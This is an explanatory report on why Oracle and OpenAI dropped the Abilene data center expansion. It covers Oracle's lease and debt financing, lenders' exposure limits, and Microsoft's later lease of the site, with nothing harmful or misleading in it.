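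But OpenAI had planned to use Shackelford since September 2025 and would have had those first chips whether or not it also expanded in Abilene. Dropping the expansion saved time only if the replacement capacity, which would be added to existing plans at another campus, will be ready sooner than the expansion would have been. Neither company has said where the 600 megawatts went or when they would be ready. If they come at the end of a long construction schedule, OpenAI may have gained little or no time.

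CNBC's point about larger clusters could also explain why OpenAI preferred another site. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job, such as training a model. The expansion would have put several hundred megawatts of Rubin chips next to a campus full of Blackwell chips. Companies generally avoid mixing generations in a single training run because the slower chips slow down the faster ones. A new gigawatt-scale campus could hold a bigger cluster of only Rubin chips. This would matter less to Microsoft, which has no Blackwell chips at the site and may want the space for other kinds of work. The explanation is plausible, but only CNBC's report connects it with Abilene.

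### The winter outage

The winter cooling failure that Bloomberg reported is the weakest of the explanations. AI chips are packed too closely for air to cool them fast enough, so pumps circulate liquid past them. If the pumps or the outdoor equipment that cools the liquid fails, the operator has to shut the chips down.

This was probably a serious failure. Only two buildings were fully operating at the time, so if the plural "buildings" is accurate, OpenAI may have lost most or all of its working capacity in Abilene for several days. Oracle would have been responsible to OpenAI for the lost computing, and may have blamed Crusoe for the buildings. The timing also fits, since OpenAI reportedly turned down the extra space around February.

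Bloomberg reported that financing and OpenAI's forecasts had complicated the talks. It separately reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, but it did not say that the outage had ended the talks. Tom's Hardware combined the two, writing that the companies dropped the plan "after financing negotiations failed and winter weather disrupted" the cooling. Oracle and Crusoe both said that their relationship was strong, though they would probably have said so anyway while six buildings were unfinished.

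The companies' later decisions also suggest that the outage didn't end the expansion. Oracle kept taking over buildings from Crusoe at the base campus. Microsoft signed with Crusoe for land next to the buildings that had failed, which it probably wouldn't have done if it doubted Crusoe could keep a data center running through a Texas winter. OpenAI's next large campus is just across the line in Shackelford County, which has the same weather. The outage may have made Oracle less patient in the negotiations, but it is unlikely to have decided them.

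### Timing for OpenAI, credit for Oracle

OpenAI and Oracle may have left for different reasons, and much of the confusion comes from looking for a single one. If The Information's chronology is right, OpenAI left first and Oracle some weeks later. A later article in The Information about Microsoft's negotiations likewise described Oracle as having "walked away from the same opportunity".

OpenAI seems to have decided against the expansion because the Abilene power was late and it had other sites, some of them larger, where it could put Rubin chips. High rent caused by expensive financing may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Since OpenAI publicly kept to its plans for the other sites, its decision is weak evidence that it wanted less computing.

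None of this explains why Oracle gave up the expansion too. Oracle had another customer in mind, and the site was attractive enough for Microsoft to take within weeks. Microsoft accepted the late power, the location, the developer and Nvidia's chips. The clear change was that Microsoft would owe the rent instead of Oracle. The design may also have changed, but Crusoe could presumably have offered Oracle the new one too.

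The Journal's report fits best here, because a lender that has reached its limit for Oracle can't lend more against an Oracle lease, no matter which AI company uses the chips. Replacing Oracle with Microsoft as the tenant removes that problem, while replacing OpenAI with another customer would only ease worries about OpenAI's ability to pay. According to Benzinga, lenders had grown cautious partly because Oracle had more debt than its peers and was spending more cash than it brought in.

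It is also possible that Oracle's alternative customer dropped out. Or Oracle may have decided that it had enough to build, which would be sensible in its position even if no lender had refused to fund it. The Pimco talks show that money was available for at least some of its projects. If OpenAI and Oracle decided jointly, as Bloomberg's story implies, timing and financing are harder to separate, because slow negotiations over money also delay the opening.

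OpenAI probably lost interest because power would arrive late and it had better alternatives. Oracle probably did not keep the site for another customer because it had limited ability to finance another large lease. The second conclusion is less certain because it depends on one anonymous account of Oracle's plans and a newspaper report about lenders that Oracle disputed in general terms. If it is correct, money was available for a data center in Abilene, but too few lenders were willing to take on more of Oracle's debt.

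## How was Oracle paying for its data centers, and why were lenders worried?

Oracle paid for its other data centers much as it did for the base campus in Abilene. It bought the chips with money it earned, borrowed or raised by selling shares, while developers constructed the buildings with loans backed by the rent Oracle would pay. By early 2026 Oracle and the developers both had large debts, and repayment of both depended on Oracle being able to pay. Banks that had lent to different developers in different states were, in effect, exposed to the same company through each loan.

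### Oracle buys the chips and developers borrow for the buildings

On 10 December 2025, Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, told analysts that Oracle pays nothing on a lease until the developer delivers a finished data center with its utilities. Oracle's transcript, *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, also shows that the vast majority of its capital spending goes to equipment.

Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is an example of how developers borrow. The developer, Related Digital, and the investment firm Blackstone set up a company solely to own the campus, and that company sold $14 billion of bonds. According to KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, an Oracle subsidiary has leased the whole campus and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. The leases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so nearly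 all of the rent is available to repay the bonds.

The bondholders lent to the company that owns the campus, not to Oracle, but they still depended on Oracle's creditworthiness because the facility's cash flows are Oracle's rent. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund to finance the world’s biggest* is misleading when it concludes that they were relying on the cash flows and not on Oracle's creditworthiness. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, lists it among deals where the bond "tracks the tenant's own credit". KBRA rated the bonds BBB, the same grade that S&P gives Oracle. The bondholders do have the buildings as collateral, which holders of Oracle's ordinary bonds do not.

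This arrangement keeps the developers' debt off Oracle's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building, and even then the liability is the rent it owes, not the developer's loan. Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report to regulators for the quarter ending 30 November, listed about $24 billion of lease liabilities on the balance sheet. A footnote disclosed another $248 billion of commitments for leases that had not started, almost all for data centers and cloud capacity.

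Those leases last 15 to 19 years and mostly begin between December 2025 and May 2028. Spread evenly over those terms, the $248 billion comes to $13 billion to $17 billion a year. Oracle had paid about $1.4 billion for its existing leases in the previous six months, so the new leases would raise its annual rent more than fivefold.

The commitments had been about $100 billion three months earlier, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, noted that the new figure appeared a day after Oracle's earnings release and analyst call, so analysts had no chance to ask about it.

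### Why Oracle spends before OpenAI pays

Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, argued on the December call that very little time passes between when Oracle starts paying for a data center and when a customer starts paying Oracle. He said Oracle pays no rent until the data center is ready, and then needs only a couple of months to install the equipment and hand it over to the customer.

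This is a fair answer about the rent but not about the chips, because Oracle pays up front for the chips it buys, while customers pay to use them over several years. Magouyrk acknowledged that this was the most cash-intensive way to fill a data center. Oracle was also working on deals that would reduce how much it had to borrow, in which customers supply their own chips, or chip suppliers rent them to Oracle and collect as the customer pays.

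Oracle's contracts would bring in money slowly. At the end of November, it had $523 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned (its "remaining performance obligations"). It expected to earn about 10% of that, or about $52 billion, within a year, 30% over the following two years, 35% over the two after that, and the rest later. Oracle also had to pay for staff, power, rent and interest out of the first year's $52 billion.

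OpenAI was expected to account for more than half of the backlog, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hoffman's *The AI race is getting monstrously expensive. Can Oracle afford it?* (2026). OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle runs for five years from 2027, according to another Journal report summarized by Fahrutdinov of the investment site Oninvest. Oracle was thus raising money in 2025 and 2026 based on expected payments that would mostly arrive later, from a company that was losing money.

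The leases also last much longer than OpenAI's five-year contract, so Oracle will still owe at least ten years of rent on most of the buildings after the contract ends. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026) warned in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* that Oracle could be left with the obligations if demand weakened.

When an analyst asked what would happen if a large customer couldn't pay, Magouyrk said that Oracle can move computing capacity between customers within hours, and that new customers usually start using it in two or three days. Oracle does this routinely with a few thousand chips at a time. Finding new customers for several gigawatts would be much harder, especially since OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak everywhere.

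### Oracle's finances before the Abilene news

When Bloomberg published its Abilene story on 6 March, Oracle's latest detailed accounts were for the end of November. The table compares borrowings with May 2025, lease commitments with the previous quarter, the cash-flow figures and the backlog with a year earlier, and planned capex with the September forecast.

| | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
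|---|---|---|
| Notes payable and other borrowings | $108.1 billion | $92.6 billion |
| Lease commitments not yet on the balance sheet | $248 billion | about $100 billion |
| Cash from operations, past four quarters | $22.3 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Capex, past four quarters | $35.5 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Free cash flow, past four quarters | −$13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Planned capex, year to May 2026 | $50 billion | $35 billion |
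| Remaining performance obligations | $523.3 billion | $97.3 billion |

Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditures (capex), had turned negative because capex more than tripled while Oracle's other business grew steadily. Most of the decline was recent. In the last of the four quarters, Oracle spent $12 billion on capex and generated $2.1 billion in cash from operations.

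Oracle had spent $20.5 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, so the $50 billion plan meant spending almost $30 billion in the second half. Gerut (2026) reported in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* that analysts expected about $22 billion of cash from operations for the full year. That would leave a gap of about $28 billion, before nearly $6 billion of dividends. Oracle had just under $20 billion in cash and securities at the end of November, so it would have needed outside money even if it had signed no more contracts.

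Oracle's shares fell 11% the day after it raised its capital spending plan (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). Kehring had told analysts that the additional $15 billion would serve new contracts that could start quickly and add $4 billion of revenue in the next fiscal year. At that rate, Oracle would need almost four years to recover the equipment spending, not counting running costs, although revenue might rise after the first year.

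Oracle was also cutting jobs in a restructuring that would cost up to $1.6 billion, mainly in severance. Gerut noted a Bloomberg report from early March that Oracle was considering thousands more layoffs. Layoffs could pay for only a small part of the data centers. If Oracle cut 10,000 employees who each cost it $200,000 a year, it would save $2 billion annually, or 4% of its planned capital spending.

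As Hoffman wrote, the largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft) have older businesses that produce enough cash to pay for a large part of their AI spending, whereas Oracle was planning to spend more than twice what its operations brought in. If AI revenue disappointed, Microsoft could build less and rely on income from its other products, but Oracle would still owe payments on its loans and leases.

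The hyperscalers borrow too, so Oracle differs from them in degree. Meta had sold a larger bond than Oracle's a few months earlier, and it used outside investors to finance a campus in Louisiana. According to Benzinga, Morgan Stanley expected big tech companies to fund only about half of a projected $3 trillion of investment through 2028 from their own resources.

### How risky did investors think Oracle was?

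A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors become more worried about the borrower. On 11 December 2025, a five-year swap on Oracle's debt cost as much as 1.41% of the insured amount per year, the most since April 2009. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost $141,000 a year.

Under the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, this price implies a roughly 11% chance that Oracle would default within five years. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of protection want a profit on top of their expected losses and some investors bought Oracle swaps as a bet against AI spending in general. Ford and King described the swaps as a barometer of AI risk for the whole credit market. Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth management business, told Fortune that Oracle's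 swap prices were on the first screen she looked at every morning.

The rating agencies were less worried. Moody's rated Oracle Baa2, and S&P and Fitch gave it the equivalent rating, BBB. This is the second-lowest investment-grade rating, and it was below those of the four largest hyperscalers. Moody's and S&P also had negative outlooks on Oracle, meaning they were more likely to lower its rating than to raise it.

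Two downgrades would have made Oracle's debt "junk". Many insurers and bond funds can hold little or no junk debt, so some would have had to sell. The developers would have been in trouble too, because the ratings on their bonds depend on Oracle's. Oracle repeatedly promised to keep its investment-grade rating. UBS analysts thought a fall to junk was unlikely, according to The Next Web.

Some bondholders sued Oracle in January 2026. They alleged that it had misled them about how much more money it planned to raise, and that the later fundraising had caused a "swift and bracing" selloff, as Hoffman recounts. Whether or not the allegations are true, lending to a company growing this fast is difficult because every new loan or lease makes the existing lenders' position a little riskier. In late 2025, they couldn't know how many more were coming.

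### The February fundraising

On 1 February 2026, Oracle (2026) tried to settle that question by announcing its fundraising for the whole year. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion, about half from bonds and half from shares. It would sell the bonds in a single offering and did not expect to issue any more in 2026. The shares would include up to $20 billion of new common stock, sold gradually at the market price, and mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend until it converts into common stock.

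Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds the next day. Investors placed a record $129 billion of orders, slightly more than the $125 billion for Meta's sale. Orders overstate demand, because investors often ask for more bonds than they want, expecting to get only a fraction. Still, Oracle could clearly have sold more. Oracle (2026) reported in March that it had raised $30 billion within days, including the preferred stock, and had not yet started selling the common stock.

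The price of Oracle's credit default swaps fell 17%, according to Fortune (2026), while its shares closed almost 3% lower. Both reactions make sense because selling new shares protects lenders, who take losses only after shareholders do, but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that Bank of America's analysts also liked knowing how much Oracle would borrow.

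Oracle's shares had been rising that Monday until the company posted on X that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments". It was responding to reports that Nvidia might invest less in OpenAI than planned. Investors took the post as a reminder that OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, needed to keep raising money to pay its bills.

A month before the Abilene news, Oracle could easily borrow $25 billion in its own name, so the expansion wasn't dropped because Oracle had run out of credit. Investors were more worried about how much it would need later. Benzinga reports that Morgan Stanley's credit analysts estimated Oracle would have to raise more than $100 billion through 2027 and early 2028, on top of the $50 billion for 2026.

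Magouyrk gave analysts a much lower figure in December, saying Oracle would need to raise less than $100 billion, "if not substantially less", to complete its build-out. He gave no dates, and may have been counting on customers and suppliers to pay for many of the chips. If Morgan Stanley was right, the February fundraising covered less than a third of what Oracle needed.

### The $38 billion loan and the limits on lending

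Developers found it harder to borrow than Oracle did, even though Oracle's rent backed their loans. The biggest test of their ability to borrow was a package of about $38 billion for Vantage Data Centers to develop two of the campuses in the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported in September that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading the deal. Fahrutdinov gives the split as $23.25 billion for Shackelford County, Texas, and $14.75 billion for Wisconsin. The loans were for four years, with two possible one-year extensions.

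No bank wants to hold a loan of that size alone, so a few banks promise the borrower the full amount and then sell most of the loan to other lenders, a process known as syndication. The borrower gets its money even if the sale goes badly, but the original banks then have to keep whatever they can't sell, which uses up money and capital they had intended for other loans.

Banks also limit how much they can lose if any one company fails. For data center loans, this exposure limit can apply to the tenant as well as the borrower. Suppose a bank will risk no more than $3 billion on Oracle. It has provided $1.5 billion of the loan to Vantage and $1 billion of a loan for Oracle's campus in New Mexico, and has given Oracle a $500 million credit line. The bank has reached its limit. If Crusoe asked for a loan to build another data center for Oracle, the bank would have to refuse, even if it had never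 lent to Crusoe and thought the project was good.

The number of such loans was growing quickly. In November 2025, about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for the New Mexico campus, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). MUFG also helped lead that deal, and the banks were about to start selling the loan to others. Including the $9.4 billion for the base campus in Abilene, banks had by then agreed to lend about $65 billion against Oracle's rent, equal to 60% of everything Oracle had borrowed itself.

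A person familiar with the sale of the $38 billion loan told Business Insider, for *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, that JPMorgan was finding less interest in the last pieces. The person said that both projects were fully financed, that the sale had been successful overall, and that a slowdown was no surprise at the end of such a large deal. But banks and other investors had become wary of too much exposure to Oracle.

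The Financial Times later gave a gloomier account. JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months trying to distribute the debt, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*. Some banks had reportedly tried to sell their portions at a discount to non-bank investors. A bank that sells $1 billion of loans at 98 cents on the dollar, for example, loses $20 million, but it might accept that loss to make room for new business.

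Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group told the Financial Times that the sums were "out of scale to anything we've thought about, ever" and that banks "very quickly start choking". He helps run a business that takes on banks' credit risk for a fee, so he has an interest in banks feeling overextended, but the size of the loans supports his point.

Banks were also considering "significant risk transfers", in which a bank keeps a loan but pays outside investors to take some of the losses if the borrower defaults. Morgan Stanley had looked at one as early as December, according to Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that Frank Benhamou of the fund manager Cheyne Capital considers data center loans riskier than the loans banks usually cover with such transfers. A typical transfer covers many loans to different companies, whereas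 data center loans depend on a few operators and on construction projects that can run over budget.

Business Insider's account and the Wall Street Journal's April 2026 report suggest that most of the $38 billion had found buyers by then and that the banks couldn't sell the rest. Vantage had its money, so the two campuses weren't in danger. The next developer to seek a loan for an Oracle data center was more likely to have trouble, because the same banks had less room for another one.

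### The Michigan campus

Related Digital announced a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, with Oracle and OpenAI in October 2025. Blue Owl, which co-owns the base campus in Abilene and had been Oracle's main financial partner on its largest American sites, was expected to invest. On 17 December the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not invest. A source told Reuters that talks had stalled partly because Blue Owl considered the Michigan leases less favorable than those in its earlier deals with Oracle, according to Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion* (2025).

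Oracle replied that Related Digital had chosen an investor other than Blue Owl, "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that final negotiations were on schedule (Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025)). Both accounts may be accurate, since an investor that demands better terms can lose a deal to one that accepts less.

Oracle had described the talks as "final," but six weeks later Bank of America was still trying to raise $14 billion of debt, and other investors had balked at the risks, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026). Blackstone was considering lending to the project as well as investing in it.

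Related Digital (2026) announced on 24 April that it had secured the money for a $16 billion campus. Related Digital and Blackstone were putting in about $2 billion. The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026) reported that, after "months of stop-and-start negotiations", Pimco bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion of bonds and other investors bought the rest.

As the largest buyer, Pimco could shape the terms. Bank of America and the owners had wanted cheaper, shorter-term debt, but Pimco insisted on bonds lasting as long as Oracle's lease, according to CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal*. A developer with a four-year loan like Vantage's has to find new lenders when the loan falls due, and Oracle's credit or the data center market may be worse by then. Under Pimco's terms, Oracle's rent can pay off the debt, so the developer never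 has to refinance.

The bonds are due in 2045 and pay 7.5% interest, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks. For the first six years the owners pay only interest, which comes to $1.05 billion a year. They then repay the $14 billion over 13 years. Equal annual payments would be about $1.7 billion, including interest, and all of it has to come from Oracle's rent.

Oracle had borrowed at a much lower rate in its own name in September 2025, when it sold bonds that are also due in 2045 and pay 5.875%. On $14 billion, the difference of about 1.6 percentage points costs nearly $230 million a year. Part of the difference reflects the rise in Oracle's borrowing costs between the two sales. The rest compensates investors for construction risk, and one investor for taking $10 billion of a single project's debt. The owners pay this interest, but Oracle presumably bears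 the cost through its rent.

Investors were therefore still willing to finance a large Oracle data center in the spring of 2026, but they took months to agree and charged a lot. The Next Web, citing the investment bank TD Cowen, reported that American banks were pulling back from such projects. Bond investors could replace them, but only a few were large enough. Pimco now holds about $10 billion of Oracle's Michigan debt, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) confirmed in July, and may not want the same amount again.

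The Michigan financing was still seven weeks from completion when the Abilene expansion fell through in early March, so a loan for Abilene would have competed with it for the same investors.

### What would a 600-megawatt expansion have cost?

If the announced 600 megawatts was IT load, the expansion would have cost about $26 billion at Epoch AI's typical costs of $30 million per megawatt for hardware and $14 million per megawatt for everything else. That is close to the estimate for Microsoft's data center on the same land.

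| | Estimated cost | Who would have raised it | Likely sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | $8.4 billion | Crusoe and its partners | $5.3 billion to $7.4 billion of debt, and the rest from the owners |
| Chips and other hardware | $18 billion | Oracle | Its own cash, bonds and shares, unless a customer or supplier paid |
| Total | $26.4 billion | | |

The range for the debt depends on how much borrowing the lenders would have allowed. Debt paid for about 63% of the base campus and about 88% of the Michigan campus.

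The buildings might well have cost more than this. At the Michigan campus's rate of $16 billion for 974 megawatts, 600 megawatts would cost about $10 billion. At the base campus's cost per megawatt of IT load, it would cost $11 billion. If the 600 megawatts was total site power, the IT load would have been only about 460 megawatts, and the cost would fall to about $14 billion for hardware and $6.5 billion for the rest. The whole expansion would therefore plausibly have cost about $20 billion to $29 billion.

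Oracle's $18 billion share was much larger but less urgent. Oracle buys its equipment late in construction, so most of the money would have been due in 2027, after the year covered by its February fundraising. Unless Morgan Stanley's analysts had already counted it, the $18 billion would have added to the more than $100 billion they expected Oracle to need by early 2028. To recover it over a five-year contract, Oracle would have needed to earn $3.6 billion a year from the chips after paying for rent, power and interest.

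Crusoe needed its money first, because a developer has to pay for buildings during construction. Its loan of $5 billion to $7 billion would have been much smaller than Vantage's $38 billion, but Crusoe would have been asking for it in early 2026, when JPMorgan, which had arranged the loans for the base campus, was still trying to sell the last of Vantage's debt. That makes the Journal's account of lenders avoiding Oracle projects plausible, even though Oracle's own bonds had sold easily a few weeks earlier.

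## Who took over the site, and where did OpenAI go instead?

Microsoft agreed to lease the expansion site within three weeks of Bloomberg's report. OpenAI kept the base campus. It is relying on six other American sites for more capacity, and on a far larger one in Ohio that it leased in August 2026.

### Nvidia's deposit and the talks with Meta

Nvidia reportedly tried to fill the site before Microsoft took it. According to Techstrong IT, citing Bloomberg, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began courting Meta as a tenant. Nvidia wanted the data center to use its chips rather than those of its rival AMD. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how long the deposit would have held the site or whether it was refundable.

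Although the deposit was large for land with no buildings, it was small compared with the sale Nvidia stood to lose. Epoch AI estimates that the data center now planned there will cost $25.5 billion. If hardware makes up about two thirds of that, the deposit was less than 1% of the hardware cost.

Nvidia had some reason to worry about AMD. According to Stocktwits' *AMD Mirrors Nvidia Strategy With $300M Crusoe Backstop Deal*, The Information reported that AMD was backing a $300 million loan to Crusoe, secured by AMD's chips. AMD's support was expected to lower the interest rate to about 6%. Nvidia is a shareholder in Crusoe, but Crusoe evidently still did business with AMD.

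Meta never signed a lease, and neither Meta nor Crusoe has explained why. Nvidia still seems to have got what it wanted, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft to use Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### Microsoft's two buildings

Bloomberg reported on 24 March that Microsoft had agreed to rent the site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to rent Texas data center dropped by Oracle and OpenAI* (2026). Crusoe (2026) announced the project three days later. Microsoft had passed up a lease at the base campus before OpenAI arrived. It owns about 27% of OpenAI, as O'Brien noted, and was once OpenAI's only cloud provider.

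Crusoe is putting up two buildings, each with an IT load of 336 megawatts, and a 900-megawatt power plant that will supply them directly. These figures explain why news reports gave different sizes for the project. Bloomberg's first story apparently rounded the buildings' combined IT load of 672 megawatts to 700, while Crusoe and later reports used the plant's capacity of 900 megawatts. The whole site will also draw roughly 900 megawatts, since that is 1.34 times the IT load, close to the industry's usual ratio of total power to IT load.

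Crusoe's total of 2.1 gigawatts for Abilene is the 900 megawatts plus the base campus's 1.2 gigawatts. This is total power, though O'Brien called it "computing capacity". The combined IT load will be about 1.5 gigawatts.

The plant will be barely larger than the load, so it will have little spare capacity if a generator fails, though Crusoe is also installing batteries. *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crusoe has already had trouble running gas generators at the base campus and that another company, VoltaGrid, came in to help. Microsoft's buildings will depend much more on Crusoe's ability to run a power plant than the base campus does, because the base campus draws mainly on the grid.

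Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027, while Epoch AI gives 17 September as the date it starts operating and 11 November for the second building. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because "energized" means only that the building has power. At the base campus, Oracle began installing chips in the first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI judged that it was in full operation about three months later.

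Epoch AI took its dates from regulatory filings, which give the builders' expected completion dates, and these can slip. The base campus's fourth building was due by March 2026 according to one filing, but Epoch AI now estimates that it started up in May. Still, Epoch AI's timeline allows 22 months from land clearing to operation for Microsoft's first building, compared with 16 months for the first one at the base campus. The extra time seems reasonable for a building with three times the IT load.

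Crusoe broke ground shortly before 9 June, according to *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (Bass, 2026). Epoch AI kept the September and November dates when it updated its page on 25 July.

The $25.5 billion cost estimate may be too low, since it leaves about $8.5 billion for everything except hardware. At Crusoe's figure of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and power plant would cost about $13 billion, even if that figure applies only to IT load. That would bring the whole project to about $30 billion.

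### How much does Microsoft's lease prove?

The lease is good evidence that demand for large data center sites was strong in the spring of 2026. Microsoft agreed to take the site 18 days after Bloomberg reported it was available, and Meta had also considered it. Crusoe may have had longer to find a tenant, since OpenAI had reportedly turned down the space weeks before the report. Even so, few developers could replace a tenant for a $25 billion project within two months if customers were losing interest.

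Microsoft was also leasing heavily elsewhere. *Microsoft agrees to rent a 700-megawatt Texas data center* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the company had signed roughly $50 billion of data center leases in its most recent quarter, after pausing many such projects the year before. Microsoft could change its plans that quickly again, so a lease signed in March 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2028.

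The rent is also undisclosed. Crusoe may have accepted less from Microsoft than it had asked of Oracle, either because Microsoft's better credit made the loan cheaper or because Crusoe needed a tenant.

The expansion site had no spare electricity when Microsoft took it, though people often call such sites "powered land". Microsoft got cleared land, a developer and a plan for a gas plant. It was willing to wait until the second half of 2027 for the plant, which suggests it had few faster alternatives.

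This could give some reassurance to lenders to the base campus, who would need to find another tenant if Oracle stopped paying its rent. But the comparison is limited because Microsoft could choose the design and chips for buildings that did not exist yet. A company replacing Oracle would be moving into older buildings designed for Blackwell chips, probably at a time when AI companies were cutting back.

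The lease is not evidence that Oracle's credit is good, because Oracle is no longer part of the deal. The switch to Microsoft is consistent with lenders avoiding projects with Oracle as the tenant, but also with Oracle being able to finance the site and not wanting it. Oracle still had years of heavy spending ahead. In a November statement, it said it did not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, starting in December 2027.

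Microsoft will use the site itself and can pay for it from its other businesses, so the lease also doesn't show whether OpenAI can pay for what it has ordered.

### The Wyoming site

On 9 June 2026, the same day it promoted its 4.9 gigawatts of contracts, Crusoe announced that it had paused development of a 1.8-gigawatt campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, "at the request of our customer". The customer seemed to be retreating from a project twice the size of Microsoft's in Abilene, which would be serious evidence of weakening demand.

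The local utility, Black Hills, denied the next day that the project had paused. It was continuing without Crusoe. Jean (2026) reported in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* that the customer had already advanced more than $200 million in refundable payments to secure power equipment. Torrence and colleagues then reported that the customer was Google, which had raised concerns about Crusoe's costs and timetable. Crusoe told them that it had held exclusive talks for the site but never had a signed agreement, and a person familiar with its business said Crusoe's budget was within the customer's range.

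Local records support the view that Google wanted the site but not the developer. measuredai, a newsletter that reviewed county and utility filings, found that Google submitted a new site plan on 30 June, naming itself as developer and owner. The plan has four data center buildings instead of Crusoe's five and about a quarter less floor space. Utility filings still listed a 1.8-gigawatt load in August, so the smaller plan does not clearly mean that Google wanted less computing capacity.

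In November, Google committed $17 billion to the project, which it presented as its first data center in Wyoming (Walter, *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*, 2026). Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026) lists Related Digital, the developer of Oracle's Michigan campus, among the project's partners. The pause therefore hurt Crusoe but not demand.

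Crusoe had not counted Wyoming in its 4.9 gigawatts, so losing that project did not reduce the total. The two Abilene projects make up 2.1 gigawatts of it. The rest is two other campuses in Texas, one in Missouri and capacity for Crusoe's own cloud service. Local media have reported that Google will use one of the Texas campuses, near Amarillo, so Google had apparently not stopped working with Crusoe altogether.

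Crusoe also claims a pipeline of more than 40 gigawatts, which includes sites still under discussion with tenants. This figure deserves much less weight than the signed contracts. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Jean that most big projects by developers like Crusoe have no disclosed tenant because they don't have one. Kearl expected as many as 80% to 85% of planned projects to be canceled, mainly because there would not be enough chips to fill them. Many projects could fail even if demand for the best sites is strong.

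Torrence and colleagues also reported that Crusoe had offered Oracle the Wyoming site before approaching Google, and that Oracle was reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond the "initial Stargate site". This may help explain why Oracle left Abilene. Oracle responded that Crusoe "remains a strong and reliable partner" and that it regularly assesses new sites with the company.

If the report is right, Oracle may have had doubts about Crusoe as well as financing, but those doubts probably don't explain why the Abilene expansion ended. Crusoe was telling investors about Google's interest in Wyoming by August 2025, so Oracle had presumably turned that site down by then. A month later, Oracle announced the potential Abilene expansion, then kept negotiating over it for about another five months. It may not have counted an extension of the first campus as a new project with Crusoe. The winter outage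 could have hardened its attitude later.

### What OpenAI has in Abilene

OpenAI's existing campus kept growing after the expansion fell through. In a statement on 20 November 2026, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" and named it as the training site of "Astra-6", apparently OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Oracle did not say how much of the campus the training used. Only two buildings were running until the spring, and probably four over the summer, so OpenAI is unlikely to have had more than about half the campus for most of that time.

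Epoch AI ranks the campus second in the world by computing power, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Only SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more, with 1.48 million. Abilene ranks third by IT load because an Amazon data center in Indiana that Anthropic uses draws more electricity but has less computing power.

The ranking is based on all eight buildings running. Epoch AI estimated that the last two would start on 1 November by comparing their progress with that of earlier buildings, but Oracle's phrase "nearly complete", used almost three weeks later, suggests some work remained. With only the six buildings Oracle had confirmed as delivered, the campus would have about 764,000 H100-equivalents and rank fifth, just behind data centers owned by Meta and Microsoft.

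### The "other locations"

In the March post, Katti did not specify which of OpenAI's other sites would get the dropped capacity, and singled out the one in Wisconsin only as an example. In January, *Oracle AI Infrastructure in 2026 and Our Commitment to Local Communities* (Pitcock, 2026) had listed four Oracle campuses for OpenAI besides Abilene. SoftBank was involved in two more sites.

The table's figures for planned total power and its progress reports come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey. The exceptions are the progress reports for Shackelford County, from Oracle's November statement, and Saline Township, from Oracle (2026).

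| Site | Developer | Planned total power | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | Fully permitted; handover of Rubin racks due within weeks (November) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 GW | Foundation work (April) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | Foundation work (April) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Financed and under construction (June) |
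| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | First building framed, with delivery due by October (April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (April) |

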